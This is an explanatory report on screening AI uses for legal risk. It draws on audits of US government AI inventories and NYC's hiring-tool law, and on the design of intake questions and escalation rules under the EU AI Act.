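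Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches city governments without a formal tender, through card purchases, free subscriptions, donations and "piggyback" contracts, in which one government adopts terms that another has negotiated. Their interviews show that all these routes exist, but the researchers did not count purchases, so "most" is their judgement. The cities in the study also differed in how much they knew about AI arriving by these routes. One sent even donated software through a central review, while an IT director in another said his department struggled to learn of small purchases before they happened.

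Pilots tend to fall below the thresholds because they are small by design. *AI Procurement Checklists* describes a project that avoided the full purchasing process because it covered only one city square, though a central one. Calling a project a "pilot" may also suggest that the real decision comes later, even when the project already affects people.

In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency's AI inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) links the pilot to the agency's $300,000 contract with Palantir. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Calling the project a pilot may not have caused the omission, because the inspector general also told the SBA to create a process for collecting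 AI uses from all its offices.

### A cleared tool gets a new purpose

The IRS built an AI tool to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to choose returns for audits aimed at finding noncompliance, but all three uses share a single inventory entry. IRS officials told GAO that the uses did not need separate entries because their goals were similar. GAO replied that each unit deals with different taxpayers, so the risks could differ, and one use could be high-impact even if another is not.

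The disagreement is about whether an organisation clears a tool or a use of it. The AI Act classifies systems by purpose, so the organisation has to clear the use. Suppose the hospital clears a program for sorting patients' letters, and the personnel department later uses it to sort job applications. The hospital has bought nothing new, and anyone who looks up the program will see that it has already passed.

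### What self-reported inventories leave out

New York City, New York State and the US federal government all compile AI inventories from their agencies' own reports. Such an inventory is a poor check on an intake form, because someone who does not recognise a tool as AI will leave it off both.

In August 2026, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, followed up on a 2023 audit of New York City's AI governance. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to identify their own. Risk assessments were voluntary or consultative, so an agency could leave a tool off the inventory and decline to have it assessed. By April, the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, and according to Smart Cities Dive, it still had not agreed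 on what counts as AI.

The city's technology office responded that its annual report in March listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could come from better reporting, more use of AI or both. The city was also due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further.

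The state's own first inventory, published in December 2025, is even thinner. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that affects the public, and they listed 19 tools in total. Zou looked for systems that were already public knowledge and found several missing, including facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. State contract records showed two agencies using Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service, but the inventory listed it for only one. Agencies can ask the state to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, so they may have reported some of the missing systems to the state's technology office, which then left them out of the public list. The office did not say how many it withheld, and its director guessed that the list was shorter than it should be.

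Federal agencies have kept inventories for longer, with mixed results. In an earlier review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories. The SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026, and its officials told GAO they could not determine why earlier ones were missing. A February 2026 review found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Even with complete entries, the inventory may still leave out some uses.

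Even when an agency lists a use, it can do so too late. The IRS had begun 43 of its AI uses before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it started work on a system to identify employees or other users who might be insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025. If the hospital's form arrived this late, the compliance office would be reviewing tools that staff had used for years. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what to include and on the time needed to tell staff about those rules.

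### Listed, but not as high-impact

A use can also appear in an inventory and still avoid the duties that apply to high-impact AI. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and labelled about 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) reports 445 high-impact uses. Agencies listed another 110 uses under types that the rules presume to be high-impact, but decided that these uses were not.

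By these counts, agencies set the presumption aside for at least about 20% of the uses it covered (110 of 555). The 20% figure assumes that all 445 high-impact uses belonged to types presumed to be high-impact. If some did not, the share is higher.

Many agencies justified the decision by citing the legal test, saying that AI was not the "principal basis" for an official action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when AI informs a human decision. She thinks the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Several agencies also changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the high-impact duties, and some removed the label. The timing looks suspicious, but the deadline may also have prompted officials to check their earlier answers. Without an independent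 review, nobody can tell how many of the 110 are missed cases.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about it. But the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that decides it does none of these things publishes no bias audit, so there is little to alert the city if the employer is wrong.

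The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

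If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, its staff detected about 6% of them. This is a share of problems, not companies, since one company could have several. The comptroller described the 17 as potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them fully, so it is unclear how many were real. The department's reviewers had a formal workbook for this task and could have consulted the city's technology office, but they used neither. Their poor result is therefore weak evidence of how well they could do with help.

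All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so each had presumably accepted that the law applied to it. The comparison left out employers that wrongly thought their tools were exempt or had never considered the question.

The auditors tested the complaint route by telephone. They called 311, the city's general information line, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance website's guide, gives the counts:

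| Where the operator sent the caller | Calls |
|---|---|
| The city department that enforces the law | 3 |
| The state's Labor Department | 8 |
| The employer that was the subject of the complaint | 1 |
| Total | 12 |

All 12 calls belonged with the city department, so the operators' sensitivity was 3 of 12, or 25% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 53%). The test included no calls that belonged elsewhere, so it could not measure false alarms. The operators' task was easier than the hospital purchasing officer's in one way, because callers told them what was wrong. But operators handle questions about every city service, and a labour department is a natural guess for a complaint about hiring. They seem to have recognised the general subject but not the specific law. A screener who knows employment procedures but not the AI rules is likely to make the same mistake.

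The operators' mistakes were hard to discover afterwards. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But complaints were very rare, and if operators misdirect most complaints, a low number is weak evidence that violations are rare.

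The department agreed to adopt 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training for staff who handle complaints. Citing limited resources, it refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to monitor whether companies complete their annual bias audits.

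### Triggers that do not depend on a volunteer

An organisation can require a completed intake form before it approves something a project needs anyway, such as an order or an account. The request then triggers screening whether or not anyone suspects that the tool is high-risk.

| Trigger | When the form becomes compulsory | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Before the purchasing office places an order | Free tools, card purchases, features added under an existing contract, tools built in-house |
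| Software access | Before IT installs software or creates accounts | Public websites and new features in approved software |
| Data access | Before the people in charge of records release them | Uses by staff who can already open the records |
| Budget code | Before finance pays from certain budget lines | Free tools and AI inside a larger service |

Purchasing has the most evidence, though little of it is quantitative. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study built its AI review into a long-standing online purchasing system. An IT analyst there was "pretty confident" that the system would catch any AI, but she gave no miss rate. Most of the other cities had no such central system. In another city, AI review was a required approval step, and an IT director rejected a product because its vendor refused to reveal basic facts about performance. Elsewhere, reviewers could not block purchases,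 and some went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

Purchasing records can also reveal AI that an organisation already has. Zou's discovery about Dataminr came from contract records, which exist whether or not an agency chooses to report a tool. As of May 2025, IRS staff had yet to check thousands of contract documents for AI. An official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible, but others warned that a contract might never mention AI, as with ID.me. GAO suggested that purchasing staff work with the AI team to choose better keywords and use the full-text search in the agency's new contract software. GAO did not report how many hidden uses either method finds.

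A buyer can ask the vendor, but often won't get a full answer. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that many US state and local governments send to AI vendors. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees. The governments wanted to assess risks, but vendors often treated the form as marketing. Their answers often lacked the detail about design, testing or oversight needed to assess those risks. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation. That may be enough for an escalation trigger if the hospital sends every "yes" or vague answer about AI to a specialist and does not clear a product based on the vendor's description.

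Johnson and colleagues found that one city required every employee to open an IT request before buying new software, while in another, departments such as the police and schools could buy technology without consulting IT. A compulsory request would catch a cheap subscription that falls below the purchasing threshold, unless staff can pay by card and start using it without filing a request. The interviews show that cities can run such a system, but not how many uses it catches.

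The closest evidence on data access comes from research ethics, where another office at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent a few wrongly certified projects back to the IRB. A hospital could likewise tell the people who control personnel records to ask for a completed AI form before releasing the records to a new tool. A few anecdotes from one university cannot show how well this would work, and neither GAO nor Johnson and colleagues tested it. This check would not have caught the IRS investigators' tools, because they gathered information from the internet.

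Neither study tested budget codes, but GAO's account of IRS spending suggests that they would be weak on their own. IRS officials said AI costs are hard to track because many, such as shared computing platforms, do not belong to any single use. A budget check for AI would have missed a payment labelled "identity verification", just as the agency's purchasing staff missed the ID.me contract. A code for all software and outside data services would catch more cases but would also require many more forms.

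How much a trigger adds depends on which uses the organisation is missing. In the earlier example, ten of the hospital's 50 high-risk projects never reached the form. If all ten are subscriptions staff ordered without telling anyone, a compulsory form at the point of purchase could catch all of them. If all ten are like the head of nursing's use of a free chatbot, into which she pastes CVs, none of the four triggers would catch them, because she buys nothing, installs nothing and already has the CVs. The hospital would have to block or monitor the chatbot, or rely on her to report it herself.

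## What should the screening questions ask?

A screening form can ask for facts or for legal conclusions. The hospital's purchasing officer can answer "Does it rank people?" by looking at the product or asking the vendor. He would have to interpret the law to answer "Is this a safety component?" or "Does it threaten fundamental rights?", so a form that relies on such questions leaves him making the judgement it was supposed to pass to a lawyer.

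No study appears to have directly compared factual questions with legal ones, so the case for factual questions rests mainly on the errors people made with legal ones. Hanif and colleagues' decision tree, Schnitzer and colleagues' web tool and the exemption wizard all used legal terms at points where people went wrong.

| Legal question | What went wrong | A factual alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system significantly harm fundamental rights? | Some of Hanif and colleagues' participants thought not, because a tool that recognises patients' emotions was meant to help them | Does it infer emotions from people's faces, voices or movements? |
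| Is it a safety component of a product that needs a third-party conformity assessment? | Schnitzer and colleagues' participants did not know the product laws, and machinery law defines the term differently | Is it part of a machine, vehicle or medical device, or does it control one? |
| Is it intended for any of these prohibited practices? | Some participants considered how someone might misuse the system | What will staff use it for? |
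| Is this "research" involving "human subjects"? | Investigators in the wizard pilot gave anomalous answers in 120 of 542 cases | Will you talk to the people you study, or use records that identify them? |

Supplying the legal definition may not solve the problem, because a component can qualify as a safety component even if safety is not its purpose, as the lift-door system does. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which qualifies because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. An engineer might read the definition, think of the software as an efficiency feature and answer that it is not a safety component, but would easily recognise that it controls a gas burner.

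The European Commission's draft guidelines are a good source of facts to ask about, because a single fact separates many of their examples.

| Fact | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credit it assesses | A company's | An individual's |
| What it does with CVs | Converts them to another file format | Scores how well they fit the job |
| How it allocates work | By availability or distance | By punctuality or performance ratings |
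| Who receives the advice on a CV | Only the candidate who asked for it | A recruiter who is choosing whom to interview |

It is also useful to ask about the hospital's own role. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, lists ways an organisation that did not develop a system can take on a provider's duties under the Act. They include putting its own name on another company's high-risk system and building an AI agent to sift CVs. A project lead may not know the legal term "provider", but would know whether the product will carry the hospital's logo or whether a colleague built the agent.

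### How the exemption wizard changed

The Association for Psychological Science gives the most detailed account of a redesigned screening form. After the pilot, the form's designers made four main changes.

They first moved the questions that could exclude a study to the beginning. In a live demonstration, an investigator learned in less than four minutes that a project was not eligible for the wizard. An AI form could begin with the uses that always need a lawyer, such as hiring. This saves time, but it also immediately shows applicants which answer ruled out the quick route. If they can change that answer, the form should keep the original.

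Second, the designers cut the number of exempt categories the wizard could approve. It now handles only surveys, questionnaires, interviews, classroom research and the secondary use of data. Investigators have fewer categories to confuse, and an unusual study goes to the IRB by default. A hospital could do the same by listing a few uses that the form may clear, such as checking spelling or transcribing dictated letters, and sending everything else to the compliance office. The office would then review uses nobody had anticipated, which a list of dangerous uses would miss.

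The third change dealt with sensitive information, which the pilot version had not screened for adequately. The new version refers a study to the IRB if it collects identifiers and covers sensitive topics, which include:

- drug and alcohol use
- explicit sexual behaviour
- mental illness
- criminal behaviour
- immigration status
- personal finances

An investigator can more easily check her questionnaire against this list than judge whether the answers could harm someone. But she still has to recognise that her data identify people. An "anonymous" survey of a ward with one male nurse may identify him by sex and workplace alone.

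Finally, the designers explained "research" and "human subjects" by contrasting terms that investigators might confuse. They distinguished observation from intervention or interaction, and information about a person from information that is not about the person. They also listed activities that do not count as research, such as a report on a single case or work with death records.

UNC-Chapel Hill's *Quality Assurance (QA) and Quality Improvement (QI) Screening Checklist* pairs each of its eight statements with a contrasting description of research. For example, the statement that quality-improvement methods are "flexible" appears directly above one that research follows a fixed plan. If the project lead agrees with all eight statements, excluding the one on funding if the project is unfunded, the project is probably not research.

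But a contrast doesn't help if a statement is true of every project. One of the eight statements is that the project "may or may not share results" through publication and presentation outside the institution. That is true of both a clinical trial and a ward audit, so agreeing with it provides no information. A hospital can find such questions by answering its draft form for one project that clearly needs review and one that clearly doesn't. If a question gets the same answer both times, it may still be useful for other projects, but somebody should be able to name a project where it would be.

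### Was the new wizard more accurate?

The association reported that a comparison of the revised wizard with human review was in progress, but no results appear to have been published. Temple University's undated instructions may describe this comparison rather than the original pilot. They list Harvard, New York University and the University of Michigan among the participants. According to the instructions, the partnership would let universities run the wizard on their own platforms if the demonstration succeeded.

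A higher match rate would not by itself show that the new definitions helped, because the revised wizard handles a narrower set of studies. In the pilot, the wizard's result differed from the IRB's in about 50 of the 264 processed cases. Suppose the new exclusions had removed 64 of the 264 cases, including 30 of the mismatches. The remaining 200 would contain 20 mismatches, so the match rate would rise from 81% to 90% even though no investigator had answered any question better. Sending those 30 cases to the IRB would still be an improvement.

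To separate the effects, researchers could give the old and new definitions to different investigators and have them all classify the same studies. A hospital could test two versions of an AI question the same way, using past projects that its lawyers have already classified.

Iowa State University tested its later wizard extensively with users but still warns that researchers may misinterpret the questions. It does not report how often they do.

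### A description before the questions

Schnitzer and colleagues found that people answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose, function and setting. People often struggled to classify systems that had many functions or were still in development. In the second phase, the tool therefore collected a description of the system, including its inputs and outputs, its intended users and whether it stood alone or was part of something else. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that such prompts make classification more accurate, but they did not measure accuracy.

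It still makes sense to put the description first, because screeners who have written down what a system is for may be less likely to start imagining how someone could misuse it. They also write the description before they see which answers lead to a review, so they have less opportunity to fit it to the result they want.

The wording of a question affects the answer. If a box on the form is labelled "Description of product", the purchasing officer will probably copy the vendor's phrase, "sorts applications". A better question is "What will staff do with the result?" To answer that, he may have to ask the head of nursing, who might tell him that she plans to interview the people at the top of the list.

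### Worked examples

Schnitzer and colleagues' participants opened examples and definitions more than any other help, while links to the text of the Act were the least effective. The European Commission's online help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), now has summaries and examples for providers and deployers. A hospital could copy the relevant ones into its form.

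Screeners who match examples by name may wrongly assume that all scheduling is harmless, because the Commission gives interview scheduling as an example of a narrow procedural task. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) lists shift-scheduling algorithms among the tools that the Commission treats as presumptively high-risk. Under the draft guidelines themselves, the classification depends on what information the scheduler uses to allocate work. A scheduler falls within the listed use if it relies on workers' records of punctuality or declined shifts, but not if it assigns shifts by stated availability.

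Examples work best in pairs that look alike but have different answers. The Commission gives such a pair for software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the software only turns them into text, it performs a narrow procedural task and is not high-risk. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk because it helps determine who can get the job. Seeing both versions teaches a screener to check who or what chose the qualifications.

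### When the screener is not sure

Schnitzer and colleagues' tool had no "not sure" option. Most questions were yes-or-no, and the others offered a list of answers ending in "none of the above". Few participants looked up the expert, so telling people to ask for help is unlikely to be enough.

UNC-Chapel Hill's checklist has a similar weakness. The university tells people who are still unsure at the end to consult the IRB, but each statement has only yes and no boxes. A project lead who hesitated over one statement before ticking yes may have forgotten the doubt by the last page.

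The alternative is to put "not sure" beside every question and treat it as a yes. The wording of Cornell's decision tree for existing data, described in *Is it a study or not?*, has the same effect. The first question is whether the data come from people who "are or may be still living", and a researcher who answers yes must apply to the IRB. A researcher with old hospital records does not have to find out whether each patient has died.

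The gain from a "not sure" option depends on how many wrong answers come from people who have doubts. In the earlier example, the hospital's form missed 10 of 50 high-risk projects. Suppose four of the screeners who missed those projects would have ticked "not sure", and so would 40 of the 855 who correctly cleared a harmless project. Sensitivity would rise from 80% to 88%, and specificity would fall from 90% to about 86%. The compliance office would read ten extra harmless projects for each additional high-risk project it caught. These numbers are invented, and no study appears to have measured the real ones.

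The option does not help a screener who is confidently wrong, such as an engineer who applies the machinery definition of a safety component. Screeners could also use it to avoid looking anything up. A follow-up box labelled "What could you not find out?" would discourage that a little, and the lawyer would know from the answer what to ask the vendor.

### Reasons in the screener's own words

Participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study liked being able to explain their answers in free text, especially when they were uncertain. The explanations did not affect the result, so they were useful as a record of the person's reasoning. If the purchasing officer writes "No, it only puts the best candidates first", a lawyer can see what the system does and where the officer went wrong, which a bare "no" would not show.

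People may not write anything useful, though. Many ethics flags at the language-technology conferences came with no explanation. A hospital will probably get better explanations by requiring one sentence on a specific fact, such as what the software shows the recruiter, than by adding a comments box under every question.

Iowa State has researchers describe the study on a separate form. This makes contradictions easier to find because the description doesn't just repeat the wording of the questions, but someone has to read every description.

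### Exceptions are for experts

The first section of a form establishes whether a project has a feature that calls for review. Some forms, including Schnitzer and colleagues' tool, then let the screener decide that an exception applies.

A mistake about an exception is especially serious because it can cancel a correct answer. The purchasing officer may correctly report that a tool plays a part in hiring, then tick "narrow procedural task" because the tool seems simple. The project would then skip review, even though the first answer was enough to require it.

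The screener also lacks the information to apply the filter properly. A provider that relies on it has to document the system's purpose, why the system has a listed use, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. Even with those documents, a screener could miss profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compares hiring decisions with past patterns, which could satisfy condition (c). But the filter does not apply, because the system also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics, which a screener who thinks only about the job applicants would miss.

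The form should therefore leave out the exceptions. A lawyer can read the provider's assessment and check its entry in the EU database, as the Commission encourages buyers to do. There is precedent in research ethics, where neither OHRP's advice nor the University of Oregon's procedure lets researchers decide by themselves that their own studies are exempt.

### A worked example: the interview assistant

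Suppose the hospital wants to buy an "interview assistant". It proposes interview times that suit both recruiters and candidates, and sends reminders. It also reads candidates' CVs and puts the strongest matches at the top of the recruiter's list. The brochure describes the scheduling in detail but mentions "smart candidate lists" only once.

A poor form might include the question "Does the system perform only a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews?" The product is called an interview assistant, the head of nursing wants it for scheduling, and the question gives scheduling as an example, so the purchasing officer would probably answer yes and the form would clear the project.

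That result is wrong under the Commission's draft. Software that only schedules interviews can use the filter, but prioritizing some applications counts as evaluating candidates, even if the software also schedules interviews and recruiters can choose someone further down the list.

A better form would begin with "What will staff do with the result?", followed by four questions, each with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". The last column applies to an officer who has read only the brochure.

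| Question | Correct answer | Officer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will anyone use the software at any stage of finding or choosing people for work, from writing the advert to making the offer? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it score, rank, filter or recommend people, or decide who sees a job advert? Answer yes even if staff can change the result. | Yes | No |
| 3. Does it read CVs, test results or anything else about how well people might do the job? | Yes | Not sure |
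| 4. Does it have other functions that use information about people, including any the hospital does not plan to use? | Yes | Not sure |

If any yes or "not sure" sends the form to the compliance office, the project gets a review. The officer still gets the second question wrong, but he answers yes to the first because he knows the software helps with hiring. He is unsure about the third, so the lawyer also knows to find out what the software does with CVs.

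The lawyer asks the vendor how the assistant orders its "smart candidate lists". If it orders candidates by when they are free, the product is probably an ordinary scheduler and the lawyer can clear it. The vendor replies that the assistant orders candidates by a score for how well each one fits the job. This is profiling, so the product is high-risk and the filter cannot exempt it.

The hospital can then plan for a deployer's duties or ask for a version without the ranking. The Commission allows a procedural function to stay outside the high-risk category if it is separable and does not feed into the decision. Hiding the ranking from recruiters might not be enough, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

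These four questions are untested. Before using them, the hospital should have several purchasing officers answer them using the brochure for a product whose functions its lawyers already know. If the officers disagree about what "rank" means, it might help to add an example beneath the question, such as "a list with the best matches first".

### Would broad questions flood the reviewers?

An obvious objection is that the first question would send almost every recruitment tool to a lawyer, including email templates and calendar software.

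The Commission's lists of recruitment examples give a rough idea of the problem. They contain nine high-risk systems and 11 others, and five of those 11 have the listed use but pass the filter. The counts below come from answering the first two questions literally for each example.

| Question | High-risk examples with a yes | Other examples with a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any part in finding or choosing people for work | 9 of 9 | At least 5 of 11 |
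| 2. Scores, ranks, filters or recommends people, or decides who sees a job advert | 9 of 9 | At most 2 of 11 |

The first question produces clear false alarms for the scheduler, the CV database, the check of professional registrations, the acknowledgement emails and the tool that finds discriminatory wording in adverts. Several other cases depend on how broadly the screener reads "finding people". The second question avoids most of these, so it looks like the better trigger.

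But the Commission's examples describe every relevant function, and a brochure may leave some out. For the interview assistant, the officer got the first question right and the second wrong. A screener can usually answer the first from the reason for the purchase, but the second, narrower question works well only if he knows how the product works internally. This is the main argument for accepting the first question's false alarms. A lawyer can clear a harmless scheduler after reading the form, but a ranking tool that the form has already cleared may never be reviewed again.

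But a compliance office with too many forms may read them late or carelessly, and staff who wait weeks for permission to use a calendar may stop submitting them. The hospital can reduce the number of forms without returning to legal questions. It could have a lawyer review a common scheduler once and put that exact version on an approved list, along with the functions it covers. The form would then need one more factual question about whether the product and its intended use match an entry on the list.

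## How should the answers be combined into a decision to escalate?

The form for the interview assistant escalated a project if the officer answered "yes" or "not sure" to any question. The hospital could instead require two yeses, or give each answer points and escalate a project above a certain total. It could also use a decision tree, in which each answer either leads to another question or ends the screening.

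Suppose a form asks three questions about each of the 1,000 projects in the earlier example, 50 of which are high-risk. Each question gets a yes for 70% of the high-risk projects and a no for 90% of the others. Suppose the errors are also independent, so a wrong answer to one question does not make a wrong answer to another more likely.

If a single yes escalates a project, the form misses a high-risk project only when all three answers are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But a harmless project gets three noes only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the form wrongly escalates the other 27.1% of harmless projects.

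| Rule | Missed cases (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Projects to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question alone | 15 | 95 | 130 |
| Any yes of three | 1 | 257 | 306 |
| Two or more yeses | 11 | 27 | 66 |
| Three yeses | 33 | 1 | 18 |
| Tree: yes to question 1, or yes to both 2 and 3 | 8 | 104 | 146 |

A score that gives every yes one point just counts the yeses, so it produces the same results as the rows above. The tree can treat two projects with one yes each differently, depending on which question got the yes. That makes sense if the first question is more reliable than the others or concerns something worse, but here all three are equally good.

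*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formulas for medical tests. It also shows that accuracy is unchanged when tests are given one after another and stopped once the result is settled. A form that stopped at the first yes would save only 356 of the 3,000 answers, because most projects are harmless and get a no each time. The compliance office would also lose answers that could help it decide which forms to read first.

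Requiring two yeses would avoid 231 false alarms and add about nine misses if all three questions tested for the same thing. Suppose instead that one asks about hiring, one about examining trainee nurses and one about emergency triage. A tool that ranks CVs should get exactly one yes, so the two-yes rule would clear it even if the purchasing officer answered every question correctly. One listed use can make a system high-risk under the AI Act, so a yes about any of them should be enough to escalate. Counting yeses is better suited to several questions about one fact, such as different ways of asking whether software ranks people.

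### When one misunderstanding spoils every answer

The any-yes rule misses so few cases in the example because a second or third question catches what the first one missed. The rule works less well if the same misunderstanding causes all three errors. An officer who has read only a brochure that leaves out the ranking function may answer no to every question about ranking. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* makes a similar point about diagnostic tests for animals, which tend to be wrong about the same cases when they work on similar principles.

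Suppose that in 10 of the 50 high-risk projects, the product brochure hides the relevant facts, so the officer answers no to all three questions. In the other 40, each question independently has an 87.5% chance of a yes. Each question still catches 70% of the 50 projects, but the rules now perform very differently.

| Rule | Misses with independent errors | Misses with 10 misleading brochures |
|---|---|---|
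| Any yes | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Two or more yeses | 10.8 | 11.7 |

When the first question misses a high-risk project, the second now catches it 29% of the time instead of 70%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this effect for pairs of medical tests. If the three questions always missed the same projects, the form would miss 15, as many as with a single question.

Errors on harmless projects can be correlated too, for instance if an officer thinks every database "profiles" people. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that this kind of correlation reduces the false alarms from an any-yes rule. If these errors are not correlated here, the any-yes rule still raises 231 more false alarms than the two-yes rule, but now avoids fewer than two misses. Adding more questions about the brochure would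 not help much, but a question that requires the officer to contact the vendor might.

### How many false alarms is a missed case worth?

The choice between rules depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a project is high-risk, given its answers. Let *c* be the loss from a needless review and *L* the loss from a missed case. A needed review counts as no loss.

- Escalating the project has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, because the review is needless if the project is harmless.
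- Clearing it has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, because the hospital misses a case if the project is high-risk.

Escalation is the cheaper choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Doctors can use the same threshold to decide on treatment. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so a patient should have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. If missing a high-risk project is fifty times as harmful as a needless review, the threshold is 1 / (50 + 1), or about 2%.

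To apply the threshold, the hospital needs to know how likely a project is to be high-risk after each possible set of answers. With independent errors, the three-question form gives these results:

| Yeses | High-risk projects | Other projects | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 692.6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 230.9 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 22.1 | 25.7 | 46% |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 95% |

One yes brings the probability to 3.9%, which is above the 2% threshold, so the hospital should escalate on any yes. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a review, the threshold would be 9% and the hospital should require two yeses.

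Nobody can say exactly how much worse it is to miss an unlawful hiring tool than to spend a lawyer's time on a review, but a rough ratio is enough to choose a rule. The any-yes rule is the best of these counting rules if a miss is between about 24 and 513 times as bad as a review. Above 513, even projects with no yeses deserve a review. With the ten misleading brochures, however, the any-yes rule beats the two-yes rule only if a miss is more than about 141 times as bad.

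The best rule also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of a facilities department's projects are high-risk, a project with one yes has just a 0.8% chance of being high-risk. At a fifty-to-one ratio, that department should require two yeses on this form, while a department with a base rate of 5% should require one. This again assumes that the questions all test for the same thing.

A well-designed weighted score makes the same calculation when the questions differ in quality. In the example, a yes is seven times as common among high-risk projects as among others (70% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of high risk by seven. A no divides them by three. The odds start at 50 to 950, and one yes and two noes change them to about 1 to 24, which is the 3.9% in the table. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a points system. An organisation can work out the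 right points only if it knows how often high-risk and harmless projects get each answer. Few organisations are likely to have that information, so panels usually choose the points by judgement.

### When reviewers run out of time

The threshold gives every needless review the same weight, however many there are. That assumption fails when the compliance office has more forms than it can read, for example if its lawyers can review 150 projects before the contracts are signed and the any-yes rule sends them 306.

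| How the office handles the forms | High-risk projects reviewed | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any yes, reviewed in order of arrival | 24 | 26 |
| Two or more yeses, all reviewed | 39 | 11 |
| Any yes, most yeses reviewed first | 43 | 7 |

If the lawyers review projects in order of arrival, the cautious rule misses more than twice as many cases as the two-yes rule, because harmless projects take up the lawyers' time. Sorting the forms by number of yeses solves most of the problem. The lawyers read all 66 projects with two or three yeses, then use the remaining time for 84 of the 240 with one. The limit on the lawyers' time raises *c* in the formula, because reviewing a harmless project now also means leaving another project unread.

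*The power of simplicity* describes a similar overload at a Michigan hospital, where doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, although only about 25% needed to be there. The unit became overcrowded and the quality of care declined. A cautious screener may likewise escalate every project to avoid blame, which leaves the compliance office with no useful way to choose which ones to read.

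### Two criteria out of nine

EU data protection law has a widely used counting rule. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. This is a separate test from the AI Act's. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), from an EU advisory body, give nine criteria for recognising such processing:

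1. evaluation or scoring of people
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. data processed on a large scale
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people, including employees
8. innovative technology
9. processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

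An organisation can usually assume that meeting two criteria calls for an assessment. The examples in the guidelines show that this threshold is not strict.

| Processing | Criteria met | Assessment likely to be required? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's records of patients' genetic and health data | 3 | Yes |
| A company monitoring its employees' computers and internet use | 2 | Yes |
| An individual doctor's records of patients | 2 | No |
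| A magazine emailing a daily digest to subscribers | 1 | No |

The individual doctor meets two criteria but probably needs no assessment, while under the guidelines one criterion can sometimes be enough to require an assessment. A screener therefore still has to use judgement after counting the criteria.

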